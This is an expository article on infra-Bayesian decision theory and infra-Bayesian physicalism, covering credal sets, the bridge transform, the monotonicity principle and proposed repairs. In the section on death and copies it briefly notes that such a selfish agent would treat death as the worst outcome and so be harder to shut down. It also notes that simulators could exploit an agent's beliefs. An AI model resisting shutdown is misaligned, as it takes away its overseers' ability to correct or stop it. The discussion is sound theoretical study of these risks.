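The 2020 posts use notation that their authors now consider obsolete, and they recommend a newer introduction instead. Gelb (2025), in *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, uses only credal sets, leaving out the constants. Each hypothesis is a **crisp causal law**, a function that gives a credal set of possible futures for every policy. Gelb uses losses instead of rewards, so the agent minimises its greatest expected loss. The regret of a policy π under a law Λ is

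(worst-case loss of π under Λ) − (lowest worst-case loss that any policy achieves under Λ)

A collection of laws is learnable if some way of choosing policies makes this regret approach zero for every law in the collection as the agent gives more and more weight to the distant future. An agent that minimises its expected worst-case loss will learn the whole of a countable collection if the collection is learnable and the agent's prior gives every law in it a positive probability. If the true environment obeys one of the laws, the agent does about as well in the long run as the best guarantee available to someone who knew that law from the start, even if the environment itself isn't one of the agent's hypotheses.

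This is a rationality criterion for choices, and it deals with the failure of realizability more directly than logical induction does. Like the logical induction criterion, it describes behavior in the limit. It also depends on which collections of laws are learnable. The 2020 work left that question largely open, and researchers later answered it for some narrower problems by proving finite bounds.

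### What earlier theories already had

Statisticians and economists had used sets of probabilities for decades. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proved in 1989 that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if applying maximin to a set of distributions. Peter Walley's 1991 book on imprecise probability treats the lowest expected value of a gamble as the highest price a person is willing to pay for it. The inventors of infra-Bayesianism independently developed some of the same mathematics and found the earlier work afterwards.

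Rules for updating such sets were not new either. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025) lists three classical ones: Walley's generalized Bayes rule, Dempster's rule and the geometric rule. Walley's rule updates each distribution separately, as in the failed attempt at the coin game. The other two are special cases of the infra-Bayesian formula, at least for the lowest probability of an event. Setting g to 0 everywhere gives the geometric rule, and setting it to 1 everywhere gives Dempster's. Gilboa and Schmeidler had also studied rules in 1993 that account for what a person would have received if the event had not happened. Infra-Bayesianism is more original in applying these ideas to agents that learn through long sequences of actions, including in worlds that predict them.

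### Objections to maximin

Critics usually complain that maximin is absurdly pessimistic. In the worst case, a person has a fatal stroke within the next few seconds, but nobody plans as if that will happen. One critic imagined an agent that understands all of physics except one kind of particle. The agent assumes that the particle is malicious, and blows up a laboratory because an insecure computer there has processed data about the particle.

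An infra-Bayesian agent has many hypotheses and gives each an ordinary probability. It assumes the worst only within each hypothesis, then averages the results. Suppose a meteor might strike, and the agent must choose between spending the day at work and spending it saying goodbye to its family. If no meteor comes, work is worth 1 and goodbyes are worth 0.2. If one does, work is worth 0 and goodbyes are worth 0.1. An agent with complete Knightian uncertainty about the meteor says goodbye, because the worst case is 0.1 for goodbyes and 0 for work. An agent that gives 95% to a hypothesis without a meteor and 5% to one in which anything might happen values work at 0.95 and goodbyes at 0.195, so it goes to work. A hypothesis in which disaster strikes whatever the agent does has no influence on its choice, because it lowers the value of every option by the same amount.

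This answers the complaint about maximin by making the agent's behavior depend more on its prior. If the prior gives enough weight to a hypothesis in which disaster follows unless the agent performs some pointless ritual, the agent will perform it, as AIXI would. Infra-Bayesianism makes it easier for an agent to have a true hypothesis, but the agent still needs a sensible prior.

Another objection is that an agent need not assume the worst case. Newcomb's problem has the same solution if the agent assumes the best case and receives unlimited punishment for contradicting a prediction. Kosoy defends maximin mainly because it provides guarantees. If a hypothesis is true and the agent can learn it, the agent eventually gets at least the value it calculated for that hypothesis, while a best-case calculation gives only an upper limit. Some other rules, such as minimising the greatest possible regret,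 reduce to maximin if hypotheses may depend on the agent's utility. The guarantees are a good reason to use maximin for someone who wants them, but this does not show that every rational agent must want them.

A maximin agent also ignores weak hunches. Someone who suspects that the odd bits are slightly more likely to be 1 might place a small bet. An agent with a single credal set and utility proportional to money bets either as much as it can or nothing. The inventors again propose using several hypotheses. An agent that also considers a hypothesis in which the odd bits are predictable can try a few bets and stop if it keeps losing.

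### Objections to updating sets

Updating a set of probability distributions can make a reasoner less certain about an event whose probability it knew exactly. Suppose it knows that one coin is fair but knows nothing about the bias of another. Someone tosses both and reports only whether they match. Before the report, the probability that the fair coin landed heads was 1/2. Afterwards it equals the other coin's chance of heads if they match, or of tails if they differ, and so could be anything from 0 to 1. Philosophers call this dilation.

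Dilation can cost money. Suppose that after the report, the reasoner may pay 40 cents for a share worth $1 if the fair coin landed heads. Always buying gains 10 cents on average. But a reasoner who follows Walley's rule and maximin refuses to buy after either report, since the share might then be worth nothing, so it would do better to ignore the report.

The infra-Bayesian rule avoids this loss. When the agent hears that the coins match, it also counts what it would have gained or lost by buying if they had differed. Buying in both cases gains 10 cents whatever the second coin's bias. Buying only when the coins differ could lose 20 cents on average, because a second coin that always lands heads differs from the fair coin only when the fair coin lands tails. The agent therefore buys.

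Critics of dynamic consistency ask why the agent should still care about the report it didn't hear. In the game with Copy and Reverse Heads, someone who has seen the coin land heads might reasonably think the tails branch no longer matters and the earlier plan was mistaken. Kosoy answered that one could object to Bayes' rule in the same way, since it also ties present beliefs to a subjective starting point. An earlier self that could bind its later selves would choose the consistent rule, and the theory's learning guarantees are defined from that earlier self's point of view.

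The answer is strongest when the later self differs only in having observed more. If it has also thought for longer, the earlier plan may have been poor because the agent had not yet worked out some mathematical fact. Kosoy accepts that an agent can then have reason to trust its later reasoning more than its earlier reasoning. A logical inductor trusts its later beliefs in this way, but the basic infra-Bayesian update does not separately account for improvements that come from thought alone.

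## Infra-Bayesian physicalism and the bridge transform, 2021

The infra-Bayesian hypotheses of 2020 described the world from the agent's point of view. In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, Kosoy (2021) and Alexander Appel (Diffractor) removed that point of view by giving the agent beliefs about the outputs of programs. Their agent describes the universe without giving itself a special position, then looks for itself by asking where the universe runs the agent's program.

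### What bridge rules cost

A Cartesian agent's hypotheses need bridge rules to connect the laws of physics to the agent's camera and motors. Kosoy and Appel think that these rules probably take longer to write down than the laws themselves. If so, an agent that uses Occam's razor has to apply it to hypotheses that aren't short. Before it has any data, the agent also considers itself about as likely to be a clump of dust in outer space as a robot, because the bridge rules for the two are about equally long.

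Solomonoff induction should learn even long bridge rules quickly, because it accumulates only about a thousand bits more error than any predictor a thousand bits long. But Kosoy and Appel argue that each extra bit can slow practical agents much more. For Thompson sampling, a common method of choosing among options with unknown payoffs, one well-known guarantee requires time that grows with the square of the agent's initial uncertainty. Other problems can take far longer to learn. Suppose an agent earns a reward only by entering the right password of n binary digits, and may try again after each failure. The password adds just n bits to the true hypothesis, but finding it takes on the order of 2ⁿ attempts, which is about a thousand for 10 digits and a billion for 30.

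The password example proves that learning time can grow exponentially with the length of a hypothesis, but not that bridge rules are hard to learn in this way. A wrong password reveals almost nothing about the right one, whereas every image from a camera carries some information about how the camera works.

The complaints about what a Cartesian agent believes are more convincing. Suppose someone throws a towel over the agent's camera and every pixel goes black. The agent can describe this event in a few bits, so a hypothesis that the strength of electromagnetism changes whenever all the pixels are black is only slightly longer than ordinary physics, and the agent has to take it seriously. A physicist would dismiss the hypothesis at once, because the same event is enormously complicated to describe in terms of particles. The description has to pick out one camera from everything else in the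 universe.

A Cartesian agent also takes its own existence for granted, so it can't count its existence as evidence for the theory of evolution, which explains how it came to exist. And it may be too ready to believe that it lives in a simulation. The hypothesis that some imagined civilisation feeds it observations by a very simple rule could be much shorter than the true hypothesis, which needs long bridge rules. The simulators might then exploit the agent's belief to make it act in their favour. Kosoy and Appel expect physicalism to make such hypotheses less dominant, but not to rule them out.

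AIXI can't be counted on to learn to reason like a physicalist, even though it considers every computable way of predicting its observations. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, physicalism amounts to an unusual Cartesian prior. But specifying that prior requires the agent's source code, and a highly intelligent agent's code is long, so AIXI's prior would give physicalism a tiny probability. Translating a Cartesian hypothesis into physicalist terms also requires the source code, so an intelligent physicalist gives little credence to a division between mind and world.

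### Physics and computation in one hypothesis

The theory starts with a finite set R of programs and a finite set Σ ("sigma") of possible outputs. A **computational world** assigns one output to every program. The set of all computational worlds is

Γ = Σ^R

Gamma is the set of all functions from programs to outputs. Three programs that each output 0 or 1 give 2³ = 8 such functions, or computational worlds. Only one of the eight is correct, but an agent that hasn't run the programs can't tell which. Some programs never stop, so they have no output. The theory assigns them one anyway, which is harmless because nobody will ever see evidence about it.

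A **physical state** is a complete history of the universe described in some vocabulary, and Φ ("phi") is the set of physical states that a hypothesis considers. One hypothesis may use particles and another quantum fields, so each has its own Φ.

A **physicalist hypothesis** is a joint belief about both:

Θ ∈ □(Γ × Φ)

This reads "theta is a belief about pairs of a computational world and a physical state". The square stands for a kind of infra-Bayesian belief that differs slightly from a credal set. Its members are **contributions**, which give each pair a weight of zero or more, with a total of at most 1. At least one member must have a total of exactly 1, which makes it an ordinary probability distribution. If a contribution belongs to Θ, so does every contribution with smaller weights. Like a credal set, Θ is closed and convex, and the agent judges it by its worst member. The agent now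 minimises loss instead of maximising utility. Missing weight adds no loss, so it serves the same purpose as Nirvana did in Newcomb's problem.

The agent needs a joint belief about computation and physics because the links between them determine whether a program counts as running. Suppose a computer is about to display the output of a long calculation. The agent doesn't know the output or what the screen will show, but it knows that they will match. With links like this, it needs no separate list of which physical objects count as computers.

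### The definition of the bridge transform

Kosoy explained the idea informally to Filan (2022) in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP. The universe runs a program if the physical world would look different had the program's output been different. If the world would look the same either way, the hypothesis doesn't imply that the program is running.

A **manifest fact** is a fact about computations that the physical state settles. The theory represents the manifest facts by the set α ("alpha") of computational worlds that the physical state leaves open. The smaller the set, the more facts are manifest. For example, the fact that 7 × 9 is 63 is manifest if it holds in every world in α. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), a later restatement of the theory, explains that this fact could fail to be manifest only if nobody had ever entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator, worked it out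 in their head or arranged 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

The **bridge transform** takes a hypothesis Θ and returns a belief Br(Θ) about triples (y, α, x), where y is the correct computational world, α is the set of worlds left open and x is the physical state. A contribution θ over such triples belongs to Br(Θ) if and only if it meets two conditions:

1. supp θ ⊆ elΓ × Φ
2. pr χ (s × id)∗ θ ∈ Θ, for every function s from Γ to Γ

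The first condition is that the support of θ lies within elΓ × Φ. The support of θ is the set of triples to which θ gives some weight, and elΓ is the set of pairs (y, α) in which y is a member of α. So the physical state cannot rule out the correct computational world.

The second condition, read from right to left, describes a test. Let s be any rule that replaces each computational world with itself or another computational world.

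- (s × id)∗ applies the rule to the y in every triple, leaves α and x alone ("id" is short for identity), and moves the weight along with the triple.
- χ ("chi") deletes the weight of any triple whose new y isn't in its α.
- pr ("projection") forgets α and adds up the weights of triples that now have the same y and x.

Whatever remains must be a contribution that the original hypothesis contains. If α is the set of worlds consistent with the physical state, replacing the correct world with any other member of α shouldn't produce anything the hypothesis excludes.

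### A lamp and three possible outputs

Suppose one program can output 0, 1 or 2, which gives three computational worlds, X, Y and Z. A lamp can be dark (physical state A) whatever the output is, but can be lit (physical state B) only if the output is 0 or 1. The agent has complete Knightian uncertainty among the five possible pairs XA, YA, ZA, XB and YB, so Θ contains every contribution that gives weight only to these pairs.

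In the triple (X, {X, Y, Z}, B), the lamp is lit but supposedly compatible with all three outputs. A rule that replaces X with Z turns this triple into (Z, {X, Y, Z}, B). The new triple keeps the weight because Z is in the set, and dropping the set leaves the pair ZB. The hypothesis excludes that pair, so the original triple fails.

The triple (X, {X, Y}, B) passes the test. Replacing X with Y leaves the pair YB, which the hypothesis allows. Replacing X with Z produces a world outside the set {X, Y}, so the test deletes the weight, and a contribution with no weight belongs to every hypothesis.

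| Lamp | Worlds left open | Passes the test? | Manifest fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark (A) | X, Y, Z | Yes | None |
| Dark (A) | X, Y | Yes | The output isn't 2 |
| Dark (A) | X | Yes | The output is 0 |
| Lit (B) | X, Y, Z | No | None |
| Lit (B) | X, Y | Yes | The output isn't 2 |
| Lit (B) | X | Yes | The output is 0 |

If we count every choice of correct world, 12 triples pass with the lamp dark and 4 with it lit. Br(Θ) consists of the contributions that give weight only to those 16 triples.

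The largest set that passes gives the facts that are certain to be manifest. There are none when the lamp is dark. When it is lit, the output is certain not to be 2 but could still be 0 or 1, so the program has only partly run. Smaller sets also pass, because a closer look might show, for example, that the lamp's exact colour depends on the output. The transform can therefore establish that a program is running but never that it isn't, and this is why the theory has a monotonicity principle.

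Physical records can also be unreliable. Suppose a program outputs 0 or 1, and a faulty screen shows the right digit 90% of the time. Then the probability that the program isn't running, meaning that both outputs stay open, is at most 20%. The rule that replaces every world with "the output is 1" turns all the cases in which both are open and the screen shows 0 into cases where the screen is wrong, and the hypothesis gives those at most 10%. The same argument limits the cases in which both are open and the screen shows 1 to another 10%.

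This is a sensible result, because the faulty screen behaves exactly like one that shows a random digit 20% of the time and the true output the other 80%. Kosoy and Appel prove the general formula for one program with two outputs:

highest probability that the program isn't running = 1 − d

Here d is the total variation distance between the two outputs' probability distributions over physical states. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities they assign to each state. For the screen, d = (0.8 + 0.8)/2 = 0.8.

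### Why a single probability is not enough

The transform needs Knightian uncertainty about the outputs of programs. With ordinary probabilities, it implies that more or less every program is always running.

To see why, imagine a universe with only one physical state. Nothing physical can depend on a program's output, so the program should count as not running. Suppose the agent gives outputs 0 and 1 a probability of exactly 50% each. A distribution in which both outputs stay open then fails the test, because the rule that replaces 0 with 1 moves all the weight to 1, where the hypothesis allows only half. The only full distributions that pass are those in which the output is manifest. If the agent has Knightian uncertainty about the output, its hypothesis allows all the weight to be on 1, so the distribution with both outputs open passes.

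The same thing happens to any fact the agent is certain of. If it is sure that 2 + 2 is 4, no set that includes another answer can pass, so the universe always counts as running that calculation. This makes manifest facts look subjective, since they depend on what the agent already knows. Kosoy and Appel's partial reply is that an agent that has learned a fact is part of the universe, so the fact really is manifest in the agent. A second agent who knows that the first is a rational physicalist should agree. Kosoy and Appel consider it an open question whether this can be turned into a theorem.

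### How the agent finds itself

An agent's source code, G, is a program that takes a history of actions and observations and returns the next action. Quining is a standard method for writing a program that has access to its own code. So the agent can include in R the computation G(h) for each possible history h, and reason about which of these computations the universe runs.

In an example Kosoy gave Filan, an agent wonders whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. The agent considers its own program with the red room as input, and supposes first that the program would raise the left hand, then that it would raise the right. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the universe runs the program on that input, which is what it means for the hypothesis to predict that the agent sees a red room. The agent can work this out without a bridge rule that specifies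 which camera is its own.

This also gives the agent's existence some evidential value. In a universe that never runs G, nothing depends on what G would do, so such a universe has no effect on the agent's choices. A hypothesis has more influence if it makes the agent's existence more probable. A hypothesis that predicts too much usually has little influence, because if the universe runs the agent on every possible input, everything happens whatever the agent decides.

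### How the agent judges a policy

The agent gives each hypothesis Θᵢ a prior probability ζ(i) ("zeta of i"). It applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis separately, forgets the physical states, and averages the results:

Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) = Σᵢ ζ(i) · pr Br(Θᵢ)

The transform of the whole prior is the sum of the transformed hypotheses, each multiplied by its prior probability. It matters that the hypotheses are transformed before they are averaged. Suppose that under one hypothesis a lamp lights exactly when a program outputs 1, and under another, equally probable hypothesis it lights exactly when the program outputs 0. The lamp records the output under both hypotheses. If the agent averaged them first, a lit lamp would be equally probable for either output, so the lamp would no longer record the output.

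To evaluate a policy π, the agent keeps only the possibilities in which its program behaves as π prescribes. Kosoy and Appel reject the simplest version of this condition, which requires G(h) = π(h) for every history h, because it makes the agent responsible for copies of itself with false memories. If someone might be running the agent with invented memories, and those copies count equally, the agent can't trust its memory and so can't learn.

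They therefore apply the requirement only to **real histories**. A history is real if it meets two conditions. First, the program's response to every earlier stage of the history is a manifest fact, and each response matches the action in the history. Second, the history is consistent with the actual outputs of any programs the agent has run on its computer. Kosoy told Filan that a gap for sleep doesn't matter, because only the sequence of actions and observations has to be continuous, not the physical process.

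Let Cπ be the set of pairs (y, α) in which the program follows π on all real histories. The loss of the policy is

L(π, ζ) = (Br(ζ ⋉ Θ) ∩ ⊤Cπ)(L)

The symbol ⊤ ("top") stands for complete uncertainty over a set. The formula gives the highest expected value of the loss L among the contributions in the transformed prior that give weight only to pairs consistent with π. The agent prefers the policy that makes this value lowest.

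A choice between a $5 and a $10 bill illustrates this. The loss is $11 minus the amount received. The agent has Knightian uncertainty about its own output, and its one hypothesis links each output to the matching bill. Keeping only the cases in which it takes the $5 gives a loss of $6, and keeping only those in which it takes the $10 gives a loss of $1, so it takes the $10. If it had been certain that it would take the $10, the cases in which it takes the $5 would have had no weight and therefore zero loss, so the $5 would have looked better. Knightian uncertainty about its own behaviour prevents this error, but the agent still needs a hypothesis that links actions to results correctly. An agent that had to learn those links would face the familiar problem of when to try an action that looks bad.

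Kosoy and Appel also define a score for programs, which they name **physicalist intelligence**:

g(G) = −log Pr[L(π, ζ) ≤ L(G∗, ζ)]

Here G∗ is the policy that the program actually follows, and π is a policy drawn at random from some baseline distribution. The formula defines the intelligence of G as minus the logarithm of the probability that a random policy does at least as well as G. If one random policy in 1,024 does at least as well, the score is 10 bits. This measure is the theory's nearest equivalent to the logical induction criterion, although it gives programs a score instead of a pass or fail. The score depends on the prior, the loss function and the baseline, none of which the theory fixes.

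### Losses over experiences and over things unseen

A Cartesian agent's loss is a function of its complete life history d. A physicalist agent's loss has to be a function of y and α, the correct computational world and the manifest facts, because that is the only vocabulary all its hypotheses share. For a selfish agent, Kosoy and Appel translate one into the other as follows:

L_phys(y, α) = min over experienced histories h of [ max over complete histories d that continue h of L(d) ]

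Each history that some copy of the agent experiences counts as the worst loss it could have ended with, and the agent's loss is the smallest of these. For example, the universe might run two copies. One lives a complete life with a loss of 2. The other stops halfway, and its life could have ended with a loss anywhere from 1 to 8, so it counts as 8. The agent's loss is then 2, the smaller of the two.

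Kosoy and Appel prove that the new theory agrees with the old one when the universe is divided into an agent and an environment. They take any infra-Bayesian law in which the environment responds only to the agent's past actions, turn it into a physicalist hypothesis and apply the bridge transform. Every policy then has the same loss as before. The result still holds if the agent has a computer, as long as the programs it runs are independent of the agent's own choices. It fails for some environments that simulate the agent, as the predictor in Newcomb's problem might. A selfish physicalist counts a simulated experience as its own, so it can incur a loss in a situation that a Cartesian agent would regard as hypothetical.

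A loss function can also concern things that the agent never observes. One example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule, where small patterns called gliders travel across the grid. A physicalist agent that wants gliders has to want the universe to run the computations that make up a history with gliders in it. A finite patch of such a history counts as real if it contains every earlier cell that its later cells depend on, and if the manifest facts include the calculation of each later cell from the earlier ones. The agent then takes the best real patch and assumes the worst about the rest of the grid.

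An agent that wants diamonds works the same way, with a theory of physics in place of the rule for the grid. The designer has to choose a theory in which diamonds can be defined. A definition by chemical properties and one by molecular structure may agree in this universe but differ in others, and Kosoy and Appel see no single right choice. They didn't know how to extend the method to physical theories that involve chance.

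These agents care only about computations, so they would value a simulated diamond as much as a physical one. Kosoy agreed with Filan that such an agent could not prefer a quantum universe containing a simulation of a classical one to a classical universe containing a simulation of a quantum one. Kosoy has since renamed the theory "formal computational realism", partly because it treats a physical theory as meaningless without beliefs about computations.

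### Copies, and a quantum test

The theory does not count identical copies of an agent. A set of manifest facts either settles what the agent's program does on a given input or doesn't, and running the program on that input 80 times settles nothing more than running it once. Kosoy defended this to Filan by asking when one computer becomes two. Two servers in separate rooms look like two copies of a program. The count is less clear for two servers side by side, or for one machine that calculates every byte twice to guard against errors. Copies that see different things remain distinct because they correspond to different inputs, and a selfish agent's loss depends on whichever of these copies is best off.

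This clearly answers a question that many theories leave vague, but the answer follows from the definitions and gives little reason to accept them. Someone who thinks ten people being in pain is worse than one, even if their experiences are identical, will see it as a reason to doubt the definitions.

Quantum mechanics provided a harder test, because physicists disagree about whether a measurement has one result or many. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* applies the bridge transform to a small model in which an agent with a memory tape measures a quantum system. The hypothesis applies the Born rule, the standard formula for the probabilities of measurement results, to each measurable quantity separately, with complete Knightian uncertainty about how the quantities are correlated.

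The hoped-for exact match with the textbook account, in which each measurement has one random result, turned out not to hold. The transform can give a different probability that the universe doesn't run the agent on a particular history, and it can allow two copies of the agent with different observations to exist at once. A weaker theorem covers events whose textbook probability is close to 0 or 1. If that probability is close to 0, the highest probability that no copy of the agent experiences the event is close to 1, and if it is close to 1, the highest probability is close to 0. The theory therefore approximately recovers ordinary quantum statistics without postulating that measurements have single results. The model assumes the Born rule, so the theory doesn't explain it.

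### Proved and assumed in 2021

Kosoy and Appel did not derive the bridge transform from a principle that forces it to take this form. They justify it mainly by what they call its "pleasing mathematical properties", which they prove:

- Forgetting the manifest facts gives back the original hypothesis.
- Narrowing a hypothesis never makes its transform less informative.
- Describing the same universe in more detail never loses manifest facts.
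- Using the manifest facts as the physical states and applying the transform again adds nothing new.
- Adding programs whose outputs follow from those of other programs makes no difference.

These are good reasons to take the definition seriously, but they don't show that it is the only one with these properties. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* describes the test's use of every function from Γ to Γ as not "fully principled as of now". A computational world consists of separate outputs for separate programs, and an arbitrary function ignores that structure.

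The proofs assume finite sets of programs, outputs, physical states, actions and observations, and a finite lifetime. In the finite case, a small change in a hypothesis makes only a small change in its bridge transform. This fails in the infinite case, where a program can still count as clearly running as the physical effects of two outputs become more and more alike, but no longer count as running once those effects are identical. Kosoy later proposed extra mathematical structure for handling infinitely many programs.

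Kosoy and Appel also wanted a prior that favours simple hypotheses, but did not define one. Kosoy suggested to Filan adapting Solomonoff's prior by giving each program an oracle whose answers are subject to Knightian uncertainty. The gap affects the argument from bridge rules. A physicalist hypothesis needs no rules for a camera, but it must link the agent's program to whatever in the physical world depends on it. Without a definite prior, nobody can calculate how many bits those links require, or prove that they require fewer than bridge rules do.

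There was no practical algorithm either. Even 10 programs with two outputs each give 1,024 computational worlds and about 10³⁰⁸ sets of those worlds. The 2021 work did not establish how hard the transform is to calculate. Kosoy told Filan that the difficulty of finding a good policy would depend on the prior, as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning. For agents with an unlimited lifetime, Kosoy and Appel expected that a program could read its own code and search for a policy arbitrarily close to the best available. They left proving that physicalist intelligence has no upper limit for future work.

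The most important omission is a learning guarantee. Kosoy and Appel introduced real histories to make learning possible, but proved only one result in support of that definition, which is that the evaluation of a policy doesn't depend on what the policy would do in situations it would itself prevent. Kosoy told Filan what kind of theorem should be provable. If a harmless experiment can reveal which universe the agent is in, the agent should do as well as if it had known from the start. Kosoy later proposed a full definition of learning for these agents. It focuses on facts about computations, because a single physical experiment can do irreversible damage, and it requires regret to go to zero as the agent gets more time to compute. Kosoy did not prove that any agent satisfies this definition.

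## Objections to infra-Bayesian physicalism and attempts to repair it, 2021 onwards

Infra-Bayesian physicalism restricts what an agent can want as well as what it can believe. Under the monotonicity principle, an outcome never gets worse because more computational facts (roughly, facts about which programs the universe runs) are manifest. A physicalist agent can therefore want a program to run, or not care, but it can't want a program not to run. Kosoy told Filan that this was "the weirdest and most controversial, unclear thing about the whole framework".

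### Why the agent can't object to a program

The principle comes from combining worst-case reasoning with Kosoy and Appel's requirement that a more detailed description of the universe only narrow the agent's beliefs about which programs are running. People can describe one universe in terms of tennis balls, bacteria, atoms or quantum fields, and a finer description may reveal running programs that a coarser one missed. A coarse description therefore has to leave open every program that a finer one might reveal. Since a finer description is always possible, the agent can never rule a program out. Even if it describes everything in terms of quantum fields, something smaller might encode a great many suffering people, in Kosoy's example.

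The agent judges each option by its worst case. If it wants a program to run, the worst case is that the program isn't running, which the agent can fix by running it. But if it dislikes a program, the worst case is that the program is already running somewhere. The agent can't change that, so its dislike never affects its choices.

In symbols, the principle requires that

L(y, α) ≤ L(y, α′) whenever α ⊆ α′

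A smaller set of open computational worlds means more manifest facts, so the loss must stay the same or fall. Kosoy and Appel also worked out that if a designer ignores this rule, the agent's worst-case evaluation is the same as if each outcome had the highest loss found among all outcomes in which at least as much is running.

Kosoy gave a reader a small example. A selfish agent with no memory cares about only two experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. The universe may run the agent in neither room, in the red one, in the green one or in both. The principle then requires that

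L(neither) ≥ L(red) ≥ L(both)

L(neither) ≥ L(green) ≥ L(both)

Running nothing is always at least as bad as any other outcome, and running both is at least as good. The agent can prefer either room to the other. But suppose a designer gives it the preferences of someone who would rather not exist than be in the red room.

| Where the agent exists | Loss the designer chose | Loss the agent acts on |
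|---|---|---|
| Neither room | 3 | 10 |
| Red only | 10 | 10 |
| Green only | 0 | 5 |
| Both rooms | 5 | 5 |

The agent still prefers green to red. But it is now indifferent between the red room and not existing, and between the green room alone and both rooms together.

### Death, copies and a world of suffering

For a selfish agent, the principle makes death the worst possible outcome, which Kosoy and Appel noted would make such an agent harder to shut down. It also means that extra copies of the agent can never make an outcome worse. The selfish loss function they proposed counts only the best-off copy, so if one copy is comfortable, a million miserable ones make no difference. The principle would also allow an agent to add up some benefit for every program that runs, but Kosoy thought that counting only the best-off copy was less extreme.

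Under infra-Bayesian physicalism, the worst outcome for an unselfish agent is the destruction of everything it cares about. Such an agent can never object to creating a separate world that has no contact with this one, even if everyone there suffers. When a reader pointed out that people can easily imagine outcomes worse than the destruction of the universe and asked how the theory could describe them, Kosoy's short answer was "I don't know".

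In a review written about a year after the original article, Kosoy called this conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory and admitted that every known solution meant biting "a strange philosophical bullet". Kosoy still considered the theory the best guess about how an agent should reason as part of its world, and conjectured that all sufficiently advanced minds would come to resemble physicalist agents.

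The original article listed four possible answers. Kosoy and Appel thought the most plausible was that humans aren't perfect physicalists. They had no evolutionary need to be, and people took many centuries to stop treating human minds as special. If this is right, the theory needs an extra part for agents who think in Cartesian terms but live in a physicalist universe. That part might, for example, predict which of several copies "I" will turn out to be. This answer explains how people could have such preferences without being confused about their own minds, but nobody had written the extra part.

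The next possibility was that something is wrong with the mathematics. The obvious fix is to assume that the universe runs as few programs as its physical description allows. Kosoy and Appel rejected this in 2021 because extra detail would then not always narrow the agent's beliefs, which they expected to damage its ability to learn.

They also suggested that people who prefer death to torture might not fully believe in death. Nobody alive has died before, so a reasonable agent should give some probability to surviving in some form. Suppose that not existing has a loss of 10, torture has a loss of 9.5, and the agent gives a 10% chance to a pleasant afterlife with a loss of 0. Death then has an expected loss of 9, so the agent prefers it to torture. The arithmetic is correct, but the explanation doesn't fit the many people who would make the same choice while expecting nothing after death.

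The last answer was to accept the principle. One commenter found this fairly easy because it fitted an idea they had formed while reading about observer selection effects, that "amount of existence" is the basic currency of reality. The commenter thought evolution had given people a crude but powerful urge to avoid threats to their survival or reproduction. As a side effect, the urge to avoid suffering can become stronger than the wish to exist. On this view, a mind designed with unlimited computing power would never prefer not to exist. The commenter called the account "pretty handwave-y". The same argument would also discredit the wish to live, since evolution explains that equally well. And the account concerns only a person's own survival, whereas the principle also applies to the suffering of strangers.

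Kosoy and Appel thought the practical damage might be limited. They imagined an AI that learns a user's preferences and then acts on the nearest preferences that the principle allows. It would go wrong if it had to choose between destroying everything and something even worse, but by then things would already have gone terribly wrong. It might also create several separate worlds, some good and some bad. It would usually have no reason to, but an AI seeking a compromise between several users might give each a world of their own. If Alice's world contained atrocities against Bob, the AI would underrate the harm. Kosoy and Appel warned that they could easily have overlooked other failures.

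### Is physicalism to blame?

David Matolcsi argued in *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle* (2023) that the problem arises even without physicalism. The argument adds to infra-Bayesian reasoning one moral assumption, that torturing many perfect copies of a person in exactly the same way is less than proportionally worse than torturing one. Matolcsi defended this assumption with the example of a computer that does every calculation twice, which Kosoy had used to argue against counting identical copies.

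Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent is offered a deal in which a child gets an ice cream if the agent creates a person and tortures him for a hundred years. The agent assumes the worst about whatever it can't observe, so it supposes that the insides of quarks are full of tiny copies of this person being tortured, and one more makes almost no difference. It doesn't suppose that the quarks contain copies of the child enjoying the ice cream, because that would be good. It therefore accepts the deal.

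Some invented numbers make the steps clearer. Suppose one torture is a million times as bad as the ice cream is good, the badness of n identical tortures grows with the square root of n, and there may be up to a trillion hidden copies. The extra badness of one more is then

1,000,000 × (√(10¹² + 1) − √(10¹²)) ≈ 0.5

or half an ice cream. If badness grew in proportion to the number of copies, the extra torture would still cost a million ice creams, and the agent would refuse.

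Kosoy replied that the conclusion follows only if the agent's uncertainty allows anything at all to be simulated somewhere. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, this follows from how the theory treats finer descriptions, but it needn't hold in other infra-Bayesian theories. The reply is sound, because if an infra-Bayesian agent gives even a 1% probability to a hypothesis with no hidden copies, the expected loss from the torture is at least 1% of a million ice creams, or 10,000, and the agent refuses the deal. In the 2021 version of physicalism, no hypothesis can exclude hidden copies, so the agent can't refuse the deal for this reason.

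Matolcsi acknowledged that an agent could escape the problem by counting every copy in full, though physicalism would then need reworking because it doesn't count identical copies at all. Matolcsi still saw the asymmetry as a serious weakness. An ordinary reasoner has no reason to think that hidden tortures outnumber hidden ice creams, so it avoids the torture.

A commenter proposed changing the worst-case rule instead. Assuming the worst is sensible in everyday life because random changes to a human body or a city nearly always do harm. But some situations are worse than random. Someone who deliberately picks wrong answers on a five-choice test scores 0%, and guessing would raise that to 20%. Meteorites falling on a minefield would make it safer. Under the commenter's "Meso-Bayesianism", a completely random world has zero utility, and the agent assumes that unknown forces push towards zero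 from either side. The commenter hadn't worked out what this would do to the theory's proofs. The theory would lose at least one important guarantee, that an agent with a true hypothesis gets at least as much utility as it calculated. This guarantee is Kosoy's main defence of maximin. It would fail because, when things are worse than random, the agent would assume that unknown forces would improve them, and so could end up with less than it calculated.

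### The conservative bridge transform

*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025), whose author credits Kosoy with all the mathematics, removes the monotonicity principle. It renames the original bridge transform "liberal" and introduces a "conservative" one.

1. Apply the liberal transform.
2. Keep only the results that leave as many computational worlds open as possible, so that the universe runs no more programs than it has to.
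3. For every world still left open, add the possibility that it is the correct one.
4. Add mixtures and smaller weights, so that the result has the form of an infra-Bayesian belief.

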